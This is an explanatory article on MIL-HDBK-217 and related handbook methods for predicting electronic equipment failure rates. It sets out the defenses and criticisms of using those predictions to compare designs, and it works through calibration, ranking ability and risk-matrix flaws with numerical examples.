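# Defenses of handbook reliability prediction for comparing designs and planning logistics

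## How a handbook reliability number is calculated

A handbook reliability prediction estimates how often a piece of electronic equipment will fail. Engineers calculate it from published failure rates for the equipment's parts, before the equipment has any record in the field. The best-known handbook is the US Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment*, known as MIL-HDBK-217. It dates from the 1960s, and the Department last revised it in February 1995, with a notice that contracts should not cite it as a requirement. Telephone companies and the car industry wrote their own handbooks on the same pattern.

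Handbook predictions often differ from failure rates in the field by large factors, and engineers have argued for decades over how much that matters. Critics say the predicted number has no connection to the reasons equipment breaks. Defenders answer that an inaccurate prediction can still help people choose between two designs, stock spare parts or set a baseline for a contract. Judging that defense requires knowing what goes into the number.

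### Why anyone wants a number before there is hardware

During the Second World War, vacuum tubes failed more than any other component in electronic systems, and the groups that studied the problem pushed for testing and for stated reliability requirements. Once a requirement exists, someone has to estimate, before a design is built, whether it will meet that requirement. Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, trace reliability prediction to that need.

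Measuring reliability by testing is slow. If a product averages a million hours between failures, 100 copies have to run around the clock for more than a year to produce one expected failure. When the designer has to choose a power supply, there are no copies to test, only a parts list. Economou, writing from a network equipment company, argued in *The Merits and Limitations of Reliability Predictions* (2004) that a handbook prediction is most useful at this stage, because it is inexpensive and nothing better is available. Its value drops once prototypes exist and engineers can test them to failure.

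### Failure rate, FIT and MTBF

A *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per unit of operating time. Good electronic parts fail so rarely that engineers usually express their failure rates in *FIT*, failures per billion hours. MIL-HDBK-217 uses failures per million hours, so multiplying its figures by 1,000 converts them to FIT.

*MTBF*, mean time between failures, is one divided by the failure rate if that rate is constant. A failure rate of 2,000 FIT is therefore equivalent to an MTBF of 500,000 hours.

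### Parts count and parts stress

MIL-HDBK-217 offers two ways to get from a parts list to a failure rate. *Parts count* suits early design work and bids, when the engineer knows roughly how many parts of each type the equipment will have, how good they are and where the equipment will operate, but little else. Each type of part has a generic failure rate for the chosen environment, and the calculation is:

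equipment failure rate = sum over part types of (quantity × generic rate × quality factor)

Chips also get a learning factor, which doubles the failure rate for a device about a month into production and falls to 1 after two years. The Department of Defense expects the parts count method to give a higher failure rate than the detailed method in most cases.

The detailed method is *parts stress*. It needs a nearly finished design, because the engineer has to know how hot each part will run and how hard the circuit will drive it. Each part starts from a base failure rate, and a series of multipliers, the adjustment factors or "pi factors", scales the rate up or down. For a low-noise, high-frequency transistor the equation is:

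part failure rate = base rate × πT × πR × πS × πQ × πE

The subscripts stand for temperature, power rating, voltage stress, quality and environment. Ordinary low-frequency transistors have one more multiplier, πA, for the application. The handbook has a worked example for one of these, a silicon transistor rated at 5 watts:

| Term | In the example | Range in the handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.00074 failures per million hours | fixed for this type |
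| πT, temperature | 3.9, at 95°C inside the device | 1.0 at 25°C to 11 at 175°C |
| πA, application | 1.0 | 0.7 for switching, 1.5 for linear amplification |
| πR, power rating | 1.8, for 5 watts | 0.43 for 0.1 watt or less to 10 for 500 watts |
| πS, voltage stress | 0.29, at 60% of rated voltage | 0.11 to 1.0 |
| πQ, quality | 1.0 | 0.7 for the best military grade to 8.0 for plastic |
| πE, environment | 1.0 | 0.5 in orbit to 320 for a cannon launch |

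The product is 0.0015 failures per million hours, or 1.5 FIT.

The prediction depends heavily on the multipliers. Running the same transistor at its full rated voltage raises the prediction from 1.5 to 5.2 FIT. Moving it instead to an unoccupied equipment bay of a fighter aircraft, where πE is 43, raises the prediction to about 65 FIT. In the earlier edition, the Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991), the same worked example uses a πA of 1.5 and gives 2.3 FIT, about 50% more than the 1.5 FIT above. In a checklist for people reviewing predictions, the Department of Defense identifies temperature as the biggest influence on part failure rates and cautions that engineers often assume favorable environments and optimistic quality levels.

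Chips follow a slightly different equation, with one term for the silicon die and another for the package around it:

chip failure rate = (C1 × πT + C2 × πE) × πQ × πL

C1 grows with the complexity of the circuit, C2 grows with the number of pins, and πL is the learning factor. One of the handbook's examples is a 24-pin timing chip in the crew area of a cargo aircraft. The die contributes 0.020 × 0.29, or about 0.006, and the package contributes 0.011 × 4, or 0.044. Multiplying their sum by a quality factor of 3.1 gives 0.15 failures per million hours, which is 150 FIT. Nearly nine tenths of that comes from the package, so changing the package or moving the chip to a milder environment would lower the predicted failure rate much more than improving the die.

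The rates and factors come from regression. Analysts collected records of failures in the field and fitted coefficients relating the failure rate to device type, package, screening, temperature and stress. According to Peter and colleagues, data were so scarce that analysts kept incomplete records and treated "missing" as a category. The 1965 edition gave a single rate, 0.4 failures per million hours, for every integrated circuit on one piece of silicon. Models fitted this way are unreliable outside the range of their data. Around the time of the 1979 edition, for example, extending the model for a 4K memory chip to a 64K chip gave a predicted MTBF of 13 seconds.

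### One small board

Suppose a circuit board carries 40 resistors at 5 FIT each, 20 capacitors at 10 FIT each and 10 chips at 50 FIT each. The prediction is a sum:

(40 × 5) + (20 × 10) + (10 × 50) = 200 + 200 + 500 = 900 FIT

The full handbook procedure would add a failure rate for the board and its soldering and another for each connector. The wire between connectors gets a rate of zero. Without these additions, 900 failures per billion hours means an MTBF of about 1.1 million hours, or 127 years.

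The 127-year figure describes how often failures occur across many boards during the part of their lives when the failure rate is roughly flat. If 1,000 of these boards are running, one will fail about every 1,111 hours, or 46 days. That is about eight failures a year, an annual rate of 0.8%. The figure does not predict how long a single board will last, because it leaves out failures from capacitors drying out and solder joints cracking, which will happen to every board long before 127 years have passed.

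Economou made the same point with a product whose MTBF is 500,000 hours, or 57 years. It would wear out well before then, and he thought the useful interpretation was that about 1.75% of units fail per year. Even if units didn't wear out, the MTBF would be a poor guide to a typical lifetime. Under a constant failure rate λ, a unit survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). At t = MTBF, that is e^(−1), or 37%, so 63% of units would already have failed.

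### What the sum assumes and leaves out

The same formula shows why the rates can be added. If the board works only while every part works, and the parts fail independently, the board's chance of surviving is the product of the parts' chances. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the board behaves like a single part whose failure rate is the sum of the parts' rates.

That argument holds only if failure rates are constant, failures are independent and the equipment stops when any part fails. Real equipment sometimes violates each of these assumptions. When a cooling fan fails, the parts around it get hotter, and one failed capacitor among dozens may go unnoticed for years. For equipment with backup units, the Department of Defense refers engineers to a separate standard on reliability modeling.

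The assumption of a constant failure rate has drawn the most criticism. Engineers traditionally draw the failure rate over a product's life as a bathtub-shaped curve that starts high while manufacturing defects show up, flattens, and then rises as parts wear out. MIL-HDBK-217 covers the flat part, and only its motor models have a rate that rises with age. Peter and colleagues regard the flat part as largely a fiction and conclude that any method built on it is fundamentally flawed. Economou was less concerned. He argued that most electronic products stay on the market for two to five years, and that over such a span the constant rate is too low early and too high later, so the errors partly cancel. He conceded that over ten years it badly underestimates failures in the second half. His defense seems fair for office equipment with a short life, but it is harder to extend to a radar that has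 to work for decades.

The sum's omissions may matter more than the shape of the curve. It has no term for design errors, software faults, or damage in storage and handling. Peter and colleagues argue that by the 1990s, how often systems failed depended on manufacturing, design and software interfaces, and no longer on components. Field figures also depend on how people operate and maintain the equipment and on what they count as a failure. A technician who suspects a fault and removes a working unit from an aircraft, for example, adds to the removal count even though no part has broken. For reasons like these, the Department of Defense warned users never to assume that a prediction represents the reliability they will measure in the field.

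### The alternative: physics of failure

The main rival to the handbook is *physics of failure*, which predicts reliability by modeling the processes that break a part instead of fitting past failure counts. The engineer identifies how and where a part could fail (a solder joint cracking as it heats and cools, for instance), chooses a model for each process, estimates how much the inputs vary, computes the chance of survival over time, and accepts the design if it meets the target for the required period. The idea is about as old as the handbook, with a first symposium in 1962, but MIL-HDBK-217 never included its models because some looked too complex and others would have needed manufacturing data that companies kept secret. Peter and colleagues call the approach scientifically superior, though Pecht helped develop it and is not a neutral judge. They also admit that it does not easily combine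 several stresses, or merge many competing ways of failing into one figure for a complex system. Economou added that it is slow and needs a great deal of data. A handbook user can get a system total in an afternoon, which partly explains why the handbook stayed in use despite criticism.

### Calibration and ranking ability

Predicted failure rates can be judged by their *calibration*, which is how closely they match the rates people later observe. They can also be judged by their *ranking ability*, which is how reliably they put items in their true order, whatever their calibration.

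How close predictions come to field failure rates doesn't determine whether they rank two designs correctly. Suppose a handbook predicts 900 FIT for board A and 1,350 FIT for board B. If the field rates turn out to be 90 and 135, both predictions were ten times too high, but a buyer who chose A still got the more reliable board. If the field rates are instead 1,000 and 950, the predictions were much closer, but the same buyer got the less reliable board.

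Defenders of the handbook argue that its predictions can be useful even if they do not match field reliability. The Department of Defense listed what a designer can do with predictions, such as choosing among alternatives or finding the parts that contribute most to failure, and observed that none of these uses "requires the predicted reliability to match the field measurement". Economou likewise held that models are more valuable for comparisons than as exact results. Peter and colleagues argue that a method that ignores the causes of failure cannot compare designs either, because it may miss what makes one design worse than another. Neither side defends the accuracy of the predicted values, but they disagree about whether the predictions still rank designs correctly.

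## What defenders said the numbers were good for

The defense of handbook prediction begins with the purpose the Department of Defense stated in MIL-HDBK-217. The 1991 edition was meant to give engineers one consistent method for estimating the reliability of mature military electronics, and a common basis for comparing predictions for related or competing designs. If two companies follow the same procedure, a buyer can compare their predictions, but the design with the better prediction won't necessarily fail less often.

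Seymour Morris worked at the Air Force's Rome Laboratory, which maintained the handbook, and the Department of Defense later named him as the contact for comments on it. In 1990 he wrote that the handbook "is not intended to predict field reliability" and that it did not predict it very well in absolute terms. Morris meant this as a defense, though Peter and colleagues reprinted it as evidence against the method. His article *Use and Application of MIL-HDBK-217*, which its publisher put online in 2006, deals with misconceptions about the handbook's purpose and limits. His disclaimer is odd for a document titled *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment*, and it makes sense only if the number has some other use.

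Later writers took a similar position. Denson (1998) wrote in *The history of reliability prediction* that engineers had used predictions successfully for five decades, but only as one part of a wider reliability program. The textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* calls prediction imprecise but worthwhile, partly because it lets engineers compare design proposals.

The US space industry still relies on this defense. Satellite contracts often require a stated probability that the satellite will still be working at the end of its design life, and contractors commonly calculate it from MIL-HDBK-217 rates. Kosinski, Schow and co-authors from Raytheon and Lockheed Martin gave advice on those calculations in *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic (EEE)* (2024), written for the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the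 US government on space programs. They say it is well known in the industry that the handbook produces incorrect failure rates, but they recommend it for comparing the reliability of alternative architectures early in design. For a realistic failure rate, they recommend using data from satellites in orbit first, then life tests on the ground, and only then a handbook.

### Uses that depend on the actual failure rate

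The Department of Defense claimed that none of the uses it listed requires predictions to match field results, and this is true of some of them. An engineer deciding where to put built-in test circuits, for example, mainly needs to know which circuits fail more often than others.

It is harder to accept for other uses on the same list. The Department suggested that when one type of part keeps failing, engineers can compare the failures with the predicted rate to see whether something is wrong. Suppose the handbook predicts ten capacitor failures a year across a fleet, but sound capacitors would produce only two. A bad batch that causes eight failures a year would look normal.

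The Department also wanted predictions to inform the choice between adding a backup unit and improving the unit itself. Suppose a unit has a predicted 30% chance of failing during a mission. Adding a backup that fails independently would reduce the chance of losing both to 9% (0.3 × 0.3). Better parts that made the unit one-fifth as likely to fail would reduce its chance of failure to 6%, so they look like the right choice. But if the unit's true chance of failure is 10%, the backup would reduce the risk to 1% and the better parts only to 2%. The prediction therefore led to the wrong choice, even though it was too high by the same factor of three for both sets of parts.

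The Department acknowledged that predictions have always come closer to achieved reliability for ground equipment than for aircraft electronics, because conditions vary less from one ground system to another. It also warned that people who see the prediction only as a number that has to exceed a specified value can usually raise it above that value without changing the equipment.

### A cheap estimate before there is anything to test

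Economou made the fullest case for handbook prediction in commercial work. He defined the value of a method at any point in a product's development as its benefit minus its cost:

V(t) = B(t) − C(t)

By this measure, the value of a handbook prediction rises as the parts list fills in, peaks during development and falls once there are prototypes. The value of testing and field data peaks later, when trial production units resemble what customers will get. Economou drew that later peak slightly lower because such data are expensive to collect. His curves have no units and express his judgment as a practitioner.

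He listed nine uses for predictions: improving reliability, trading off parts, predicting uptime, comparing competing products, choosing a warranty period, stocking spares, and estimating lifetime, repair and maintenance costs. He also rated four families of methods by task. Stress testing runs real units under harsh conditions to expose weaknesses. Simulation includes physics of failure. Life analysis combines prediction tools with statistical models of how long parts last, and it uses some data from tests of the actual product.

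| Task | Handbook prediction | Stress testing | Simulation | Life analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady failure rate | Well suited, low cost | Unsuited | Generally unsuited | Well suited, medium cost |
| Reliability over the whole life cycle | Unsuited | Generally unsuited | Generally unsuited | Well suited, medium cost |
| Uptime and outages | Well suited, low cost | Unsuited | Generally unsuited | Well suited, low cost |
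| Improving reliability | Limited, low cost | Well suited, high cost | Limited, high cost | Limited, low cost |
| Comparing competing products | Well suited, low cost | Limited, high cost | Limited, high cost | Well suited, medium cost |
| Warranty, repair and maintenance costs | Limited, low cost | Unsuited | Generally unsuited | Well suited, low cost |
| Spares | Limited, low cost | Generally unsuited | Generally unsuited | Well suited, low cost |
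| Confidence in the result | Low | High | Medium | Medium |

By these ratings, life analysis is at least as suitable as handbook prediction for every task, but the handbook costs less for two of them and doesn't require a product to test. The ratings therefore support using the handbook as a stopgap. Economou considered predictions well suited to comparing competitors, but he had low confidence in their results. Although "reliability improvement" is first on his list of uses, he concluded that predictions are not appropriate for proving or improving reliability in the field.

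David Case, a compliance engineer at a wireless equipment company, was more enthusiastic. In Electronic Design's *MTBF Revisited A Tutorial* (2000), he recommended using predictions to spot weak points before production, evaluate suppliers before awarding a contract, plan support, and estimate how replacing one part with another would change warranty costs. He told readers not to overrate the MTBF figure. But if field reports disagreed with it, he wanted them to check whether they had defined failure properly and whether customers were using the product correctly, and not to blame the estimates. Those checks are sensible, but a general policy of not blaming the estimates makes it very hard to discover that a prediction was bad.

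### Five claims inside "relative use"

Defenders who say that predictions are useful in relative terms may mean that predictions can be used to rank rival products, choose between versions of one design, find the weakest parts, forecast support needs, or give everyone one agreed method. Evidence for one of these claims may provide little support for another.

The handbook covers only part failures, so its predictions can rank rival products reliably only if part failures dominate or other causes of failure are about equally common in both products. Peter and colleagues cite two surveys of why electronic systems fail. Denson attributed 22% of failures to parts, and Pecht and Nash attributed 16%. The rest came from design, manufacturing, software, management and other causes. Suppose a product has 100 failures a year, 20 of them from parts, and a rival has half as many part failures. If the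 rival's other failures are 12.5% more common, 90 instead of 80, both products have 100 failures a year.

Economou described a comparison of MTBFs as a first approximation that works if everyone follows the same procedure. But he also wrote that field reliability depends mainly on design and conditions of use, which weakens the comparison because competing companies are likely to differ in both. They may also use parts of different ages. Peter and colleagues point out that when the handbook doesn't cover a new part, engineers have to use the closest older match. A better new part can then receive the failure rate of a worse old one, so a company that adopted the new part early could lose a comparison it should have won.

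Choosing between versions of one design is easier because the same people design and build both, so much of what the handbook leaves out will be similar. The prediction only has to get the effect of the change right. Kosinski and colleagues recommend the handbook's stress method for comparing versions that differ in how hot the parts run or how hard the circuit drives them.

Critics' best example of a misleading comparison also involves temperature. According to an article in the trade magazine Electronics Cooling, reliability targets derived from the handbook initially led designers of the Comanche military helicopter to limit the temperature inside chips to 65°C. At one time, meeting that limit required cooling temperatures as low as −40°C. The resulting temperature swings were known to cause standing water and new kinds of failure. MIL-HDBK-217 has an input for steady temperature but none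 for repeated heating and cooling, so the colder version would have had a better predicted reliability. The article shows how comparing versions of one design can mislead, but it gives no failure counts for the alternatives and doesn't show how often this happens.

The handbook can identify a product's weakest parts only if its failure rates for different part types are in the right proportion. Case's example was a product with four parts, predicted to fail at 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 times per million hours. If the first part's rate comes from an old table and is four times too high, its true rate is 0.125, and the second and third parts deserve attention before it, even though it accounts for half the predicted total. The error remains even when one company makes the whole product, because it is in one row of the handbook.

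Errors like that are likely. Kosinski and colleagues consider the handbook good for resistors and capacitors built to military specifications, but they call its treatment of chip complexity antiquated and say that its models for quartz crystals, transformers, coils and fuses give incorrect results. A list of a board's worst parts ranks all of these together. Physics of failure can also rank likely failure sites, and it models how each one breaks, which helps the designer see what to fix.

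Forecasting support needs usually depends on the actual number of failures. Suppose part B costs 10 cents less than part A, and the handbook predicts that B's failure rate is 20 FIT higher. A company selling 100,000 units that run continuously through a three-year warranty would expect about 53 additional failures with B. At $500 per repair, these would cost about $26,000, more than the $10,000 saved on parts. If both predicted failure rates are five times too high, A is still more reliable, but the additional repairs would cost only about $5,300 and the company would save money by buying part B. Economou gave predictions only a "limited" rating for spares and repair costs, and he corrected them using the field record of an earlier product where he could.

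The least demanding defense of the handbook was that it gave everyone the same method. According to Electronics Cooling, before there was a standard, suppliers could base predictions on their own data, which made it hard for government buyers to compare designs or check them against a requirement. A common handbook solves that problem even if its rates are wrong. In an extreme case, the 1965 edition gave every integrated circuit the same rate, whoever made it and wherever it operated, so everyone could agree on the calculation but couldn't use it to choose between those chips.

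Agreeing on one method also conflicts with improving the numbers. Kosinski and colleagues want engineers to use the most applicable data available for each part, and they work through a sample circuit card using several sources. But suppose the maker of a chip in design A publishes test data implying 5 FIT, while a similar chip in design B has no such data and gets 50 FIT from the handbook. The difference may come entirely from the sources. Even handbooks are hard to combine with each other. For example, Telcordia SR-332, the telephone industry's version, applies its environment factor to a whole board instead of to each part.

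Some defenders say the benefit comes from the process of making a prediction rather than from the number. *Scenario Modelling*, a guide from PTC, a company that sells engineering software, attributes it to going through a design systematically and interpreting the result. An engineer who finds an overstressed transistor this way has gained something, even if they then discard the failure rate. But this is an argument for careful design review, which can be done without calculating an MTBF.

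### The argument that predictions cannot compare designs at all

Peter and colleagues reject even the relative uses, writing that methods based on MIL-HDBK-217 "cannot be used for comparison and evaluation of competing designs". They consider a calculated failure rate meaningless without knowledge of how and where a part fails, what it is made of and what stresses it has been through.

They add that the methods cannot even show how accurate a comparison is. Morris had conceded much of this in 1990. Because the data were fragmented and analysts often had to interpolate or extrapolate, he advised against putting statistical confidence intervals on the model results. That matters more for comparisons than he seems to have acknowledged. If one board is predicted at 900 FIT and another at 1,000, a buyer without an error range can't tell whether the 10% difference means anything. The same would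 be true if the second board were predicted at 2,000.

Electronics Cooling also rejects handbook methods for early assessments, baselines and initial design choices, arguing that the results vary too much. In its example, the predicted failure rate of a board with 70 memory chips ranged from 700 FIT to 4,240,460 FIT depending on the handbook, which is equivalent to an MTBF of anywhere from 163 years to ten days. This range is strong evidence against comparing an MTBF from one handbook with an MTBF from another. It is weaker evidence against using a single handbook to rank two boards. The article may also not be independent of Peter, Das and Pecht, since it recommends physics of failure software from the University of Maryland center where they worked.

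Handbook predictions seem able to compare at least some designs. If an engineer removes ten of a board's twenty capacitors and changes nothing else, the predicted failure rate falls and the real one almost certainly does too, but nobody needs a handbook to see that. People want a number for harder comparisons, such as one of Economou's examples, the choice between many parts with low failure rates and a few with high ones. Forty parts at 5 FIT each have a predicted total of 200 FIT, and three parts at 50 FIT each have a total of 150, so the three look better. They are better only if each of them fails less than about 13 times as often as each of the forty. The handbook ratio is 10, so the choice would reverse if the true ratio were more than a third higher.

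## When a wrong number still puts designs in the right order

Suppose every handbook prediction equals the true failure rate multiplied by the same constant, k. If two designs have true rates λA and λB, the ratio of their predicted rates is:

kλB / kλA = λB / λA

If every prediction is too high by the same factor, the factor cancels when two designs are compared, so their ratio and order are right whether the factor is two or a thousand. But a single good comparison with field data would then reveal the factor, and everyone could divide by it. The defense is needed only if the error varies from product to product, and in that case the order can be wrong too.

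Medical statisticians face the same issue with scores that estimate a patient's risk. They call ranking ability "discrimination", which *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* defines as putting patients in the correct order by outcome. *Calibration*, an article on the accuracy of medical risk estimates, notes that a score can discriminate well even if it overstates every patient's risk.

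For example, *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compared five models that estimated patients' risk of deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. Each model's ranking score was the chance that it assigned a higher risk to a random patient with a clot than to a random patient without one. The models scored 81% to 84%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Three had good or fairly good calibration, but in parts of the risk range, one clearly overestimated risk and another clearly underestimated it. Those two also ranked patients slightly worse than the others, but the gap in ranking was much smaller than the gap in calibration.

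### Shared error and specific error

Failure rates multiply, so it is easier to work with their logarithms, which add. The error in a prediction then has two parts:

log predicted rate = log true rate + shared error + specific error

*Shared error* multiplies every compared prediction by the same factor, like the constant k, while *specific error* differs between the designs and can reverse their order.

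Suppose design B truly fails R times as often as design A. The predictions put them in the right order if:

ln R + (log error for B − log error for A) > 0

Assume that both log errors follow a normal distribution with the same average and a standard deviation of s, and that the correlation between them is r. The difference between the errors then averages zero and has a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − r)). This gives the chance of ordering the designs correctly:

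chance of correct order = Φ( ln R / (s√(2(1 − r))) )

Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, and Φ(2) is about 98%. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, also assumed normal distributions to derive a related expression for the medical measure of ranking.

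Suppose the typical error is a factor of three, so s = ln 3. About two thirds of predictions will then be within a factor of three of the truth, once any overall bias has been removed. The formula gives these chances of a correct order:

| True ratio of failure rates, R | r = 0 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52% | 58% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 80% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 67% | 92% | over 99.9% |
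| 3 | 76% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Inaccurate predictions usually still put two designs in the right order if their failure rates differ greatly. If one design fails ten times as often as the other, the predictions will order them correctly 93% of the time, even if the errors in the two predictions are independent. If it fails only 1.5 times as often, the same predictions will order them correctly 60% of the time, which is not much better than guessing.

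Even when the errors in two predictions have a correlation of 0.9, there is a one in five chance of choosing the worse of two designs that differ by a factor of 1.5. The correlation r is the fraction of the error's variance that both predictions share, so the error specific to each has a standard deviation of s√(1 − r), which at r = 0.9 is still a factor of 1.4. To order these two designs correctly nine times out of ten, the typical specific error can't be much more than 25%, however large the shared error is.

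A buyer is in a harder position than the table suggests, because the buyer sees the predicted ratio and not the true one. Suppose about two thirds of pairs of competing designs have true failure rates within a factor of two of each other, and one design's predicted rate is half its rival's. If typical errors are a factor of three and r = 0, the design with the lower predicted rate has only a 57% chance of being better, and the best estimate is that its rival's true rate is about 1.1 times as high, not twice as high. At r = 0.9, the chance rises to 88% and the best estimate to about 1.6 times.

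### Which errors two designs have in common

Parts that appear in both designs can't affect the order. The board from the first section has 400 FIT from resistors and capacitors and 500 FIT from ten chips. Suppose a designer considers replacing the ten chips with three larger ones with a predicted total of 390 FIT. The board totals are then 900 and 790 FIT, and their order depends only on whether the ten chips together fail more often than the three. The handbook's figure for the resistors and capacitors could be off by a factor of 20 without changing the order.

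An error in the environment factor may not cancel out when two designs are compared in the same environment. In MIL-HDBK-217's equation for chips, this factor multiplies the failure rate of the package but not of the silicon die. Suppose one chip has a predicted rate of 0.006 for its die and 0.044 for its package, and another has 0.044 for its die and 0.006 for its package, so both total 0.050. If the environment factor should have been twice as high, the correct totals are 0.094 and 0.056, so using the same wrong factor for both chips hid a 1.7-fold difference between them.

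The quality factor has a similar problem. Nicholls (2007), in *New Reliability Prediction Methodology Incorporates Field and Test Experience*, explains that the handbook's developers struggled to separate the effects of part quality and environment. Historically, the military put high-grade parts in severe environments and commercial parts went into mild ones, but the regression treated quality and environment as independent. If two designs use parts of different grades, any error in the quality factor will distort the comparison between them.

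Nicholls wrote the article to promote 217Plus, a successor to MIL-HDBK-217 produced by the center where he worked. He used several handbooks to calculate the failure rate of one circuit card in two environments, "ground benign" and the rougher "ground fixed", both with an air temperature of 70°C. The table shows his results in failures per million operating hours, with the ratio between the two environments added.

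| Method | Ground benign | Ground fixed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Telecom HRD5 | 2.59 | 2.59 | 1.0 |
| 217Plus, typical commercial practice | 4.89 | 6.04 | 1.2 |
| British Telecom HRD4 | 6.72 | 9.84 | 1.5 |
| Alcatel | 19.89 | 47.27 | 2.4 |
| Bellcore Issue 4 | 35.43 | 53.14 | 1.5 |
| Bellcore Issue 5 | 137.85 | 275.70 | 2.0 |
| MIL-HDBK-217E Notice 1 | 111.36 | 165.91 | 1.5 |
| MIL-HDBK-217F Notice 1 | 35.40 | 79.46 | 2.2 |
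| MIL-HDBK-217F Notice 2 | 26.76 | 119.21 | 4.5 |

The ratios in the last column run from 1.0 to 4.5, so the handbooks differ by more than a constant factor. The ratio even doubled between two revisions of the same edition of MIL-HDBK-217. Still, the ratios vary far less than the failure rates, which span a factor of 53 in the milder environment, so much of the disagreement between handbooks cancels, as defenders would expect. This was an easy case, though, because the parts were identical in both environments. Comparing two different cards would add more sources of disagreement.

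Some specific errors consistently favor one kind of design, as when a handbook gives a new part the failure rate of an older, less reliable one. Suppose an older design fails 1.5 times as often as a new one, but the handbook overstates the new design's rate by an additional factor of two. If errors are typically a factor of three and the two designs' errors are correlated at r = 0.9, the chance of ordering the designs correctly drops from 80% to 28%, which is worse than chance.

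### Ranking more than two designs

With a longer list, the usual summary is Spearman's *rank correlation*. Rank the designs by predicted failure rate and again by measured failure rate, and let d be the difference between a design's two ranks. For n designs without ties:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 if the predicted and actual orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose there are five designs, and the predictions swap the best with the second best and the worst with the second worst. Each of those four designs is one place out, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. If the predictions instead swap the best with the worst and leave the other three in the right place, it is −0.6. Multiplying every prediction by ten changes neither result.

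Rank correlation depends on how much the designs differ as well as on how good the predictions are. Suppose the errors specific to each design are typically a factor of three. The expected rank correlation is then about 0.9 across a mixture of products whose true failure rates typically differ from the median by a factor of ten, but only about 0.3 across close competitors whose rates typically differ from it by a factor of 1.5. A study that mixed simple radios with complex radars could therefore find a high rank correlation for a method that is little help in choosing between two similar radars.

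### Failures the handbook leaves out

So far the errors have multiplied the true rate. Failures from design, manufacturing and software behave differently, because they add to the total:

total failure rate = part failure rate + rate of all other failures

Leaving out the other failures greatly exaggerates the difference between two designs, even if those failures are equally common in both. If parts cause 22% of failures, as in the Denson survey that Peter and colleagues cite, halving the part failure rate would reduce total failures by 11% and raise the MTBF by about 12%. A handbook that counts only part failures would predict a 100% increase. Eliminating part failures entirely would raise the MTBF by only 28%.

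The survey's categories add up to only 80%. The missing 20% is probably "no defect found", where technicians removed a unit and then found nothing wrong with it. *A new system-reliability assessment methodology* (Denson, Keene and Caroli, 1998), published the same year, includes that category in its method for assessing whole systems. Excluding the missing 20% would raise the parts' share to 27.5%, and halving the part failure rate would then raise the MTBF by 16%.

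Manufacturing failures alone can cancel a design's advantage in parts, as other failures could in the earlier comparison of two rival products. Manufacturing failures made up 15% of failures in Denson's survey. If design B has half as many part failures as design A, its advantage disappears once its manufacturing failures are about 73% more common than A's. If they are twice as common, B is slightly less reliable than A, but the handbook still predicts it will be twice as reliable.

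How often the handbook orders designs correctly depends on how much failures from causes other than parts vary between products. Suppose they typically vary by 20%, independently for each design, and the handbook's part failure rates are exactly right. Suppose also that design A has half as many part failures as design B. If parts cause 22% of B's failures, the handbook will order the two correctly about 69% of the time. If parts cause half of B's failures, it will be right about 96% of the time. Peter and colleagues cite a review in which parts accounted for about half of failures in some aircraft electronics in 1971, and for almost none in aircraft electronics studied in 1990. Comparing designs by their parts therefore probably made more sense when engineers first adopted the handbook than later.

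Newer methods are meant to account for these failures. Denson and colleagues adjusted a base estimate with grades for parts, design, manufacturing, system management, externally induced failures and cases where no defect was found. 217Plus uses grades of this kind. For Nicholls's circuit card in the milder environment, it predicted 0.30 failures per million hours with the best commercial practice and 19.65 with the worst, a 65-fold difference for the same parts list. MIL-HDBK-217 would give the same prediction in both cases. Nicholls doesn't compare the calculated 65-fold range with the field records of good and bad manufacturers.

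### Two analysts can agree and both be wrong

A method is *repeatable* if two analysts assessing the same design get the same figure. Grading a company's processes takes judgment, so adding the missing causes can make a prediction less repeatable. FIDES, a handbook from a group of European defense and aerospace companies, has a factor of 0.5 to 2 for part manufacturing and a factor of 1 to 8 for a company's processes. Together they can change a prediction by a factor of 32. In *Assessment of FIDES Reliability Prediction Methodology*, Gaonkar (2021) concluded that the ranking of components under FIDES also depends on who makes the prediction. Gaonkar's supervisors were Pecht and Das, two leading critics of handbook methods.

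An analyst's harshness distorts the comparison less if the same analyst assesses both designs. If that analyst is too harsh on every company by a factor of two, the error is shared and cancels when the designs are compared. If each company uses its own analyst and one is twice as harsh as the other, the difference is a specific error and stays in the comparison.

Good repeatability removes only the part of the specific error that comes from the analysts. If the handbook overstates the failure rate of one type of chip by a factor of five, every analyst will make the same mistake, and a design that uses the chip will lose comparisons it should win. The analysts' agreement may make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

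A simple, repeatable rule can still put risks in the wrong order, as risk matrices can. A risk matrix is a table that gives a rating, such as low, medium or high, for each combination of frequency and severity categories. Two people who agree on the categories will always get the same rating. However, Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a matrix can give a higher rating to a smaller risk, and that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

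*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox's work. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency category, but the second would get a higher severity category, so its overall rating would be high and the first's would be medium. Yet the first leak spills about 52 pounds a week, about five times as much as the second.

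Risk matrices can even be worse than guessing if frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose frequency and severity are scored from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as "high", and risk is frequency times severity. A hazard is rated medium if it is high on one scale only, and low if it is high on neither. If frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity, then every medium hazard is less risky than every low one. For example, a hazard with a severity of 0.65 has a frequency of 0.10 and a risk of 0.065, but is rated medium. A hazard with a severity of 0.40 has a frequency of 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, but is rated low.

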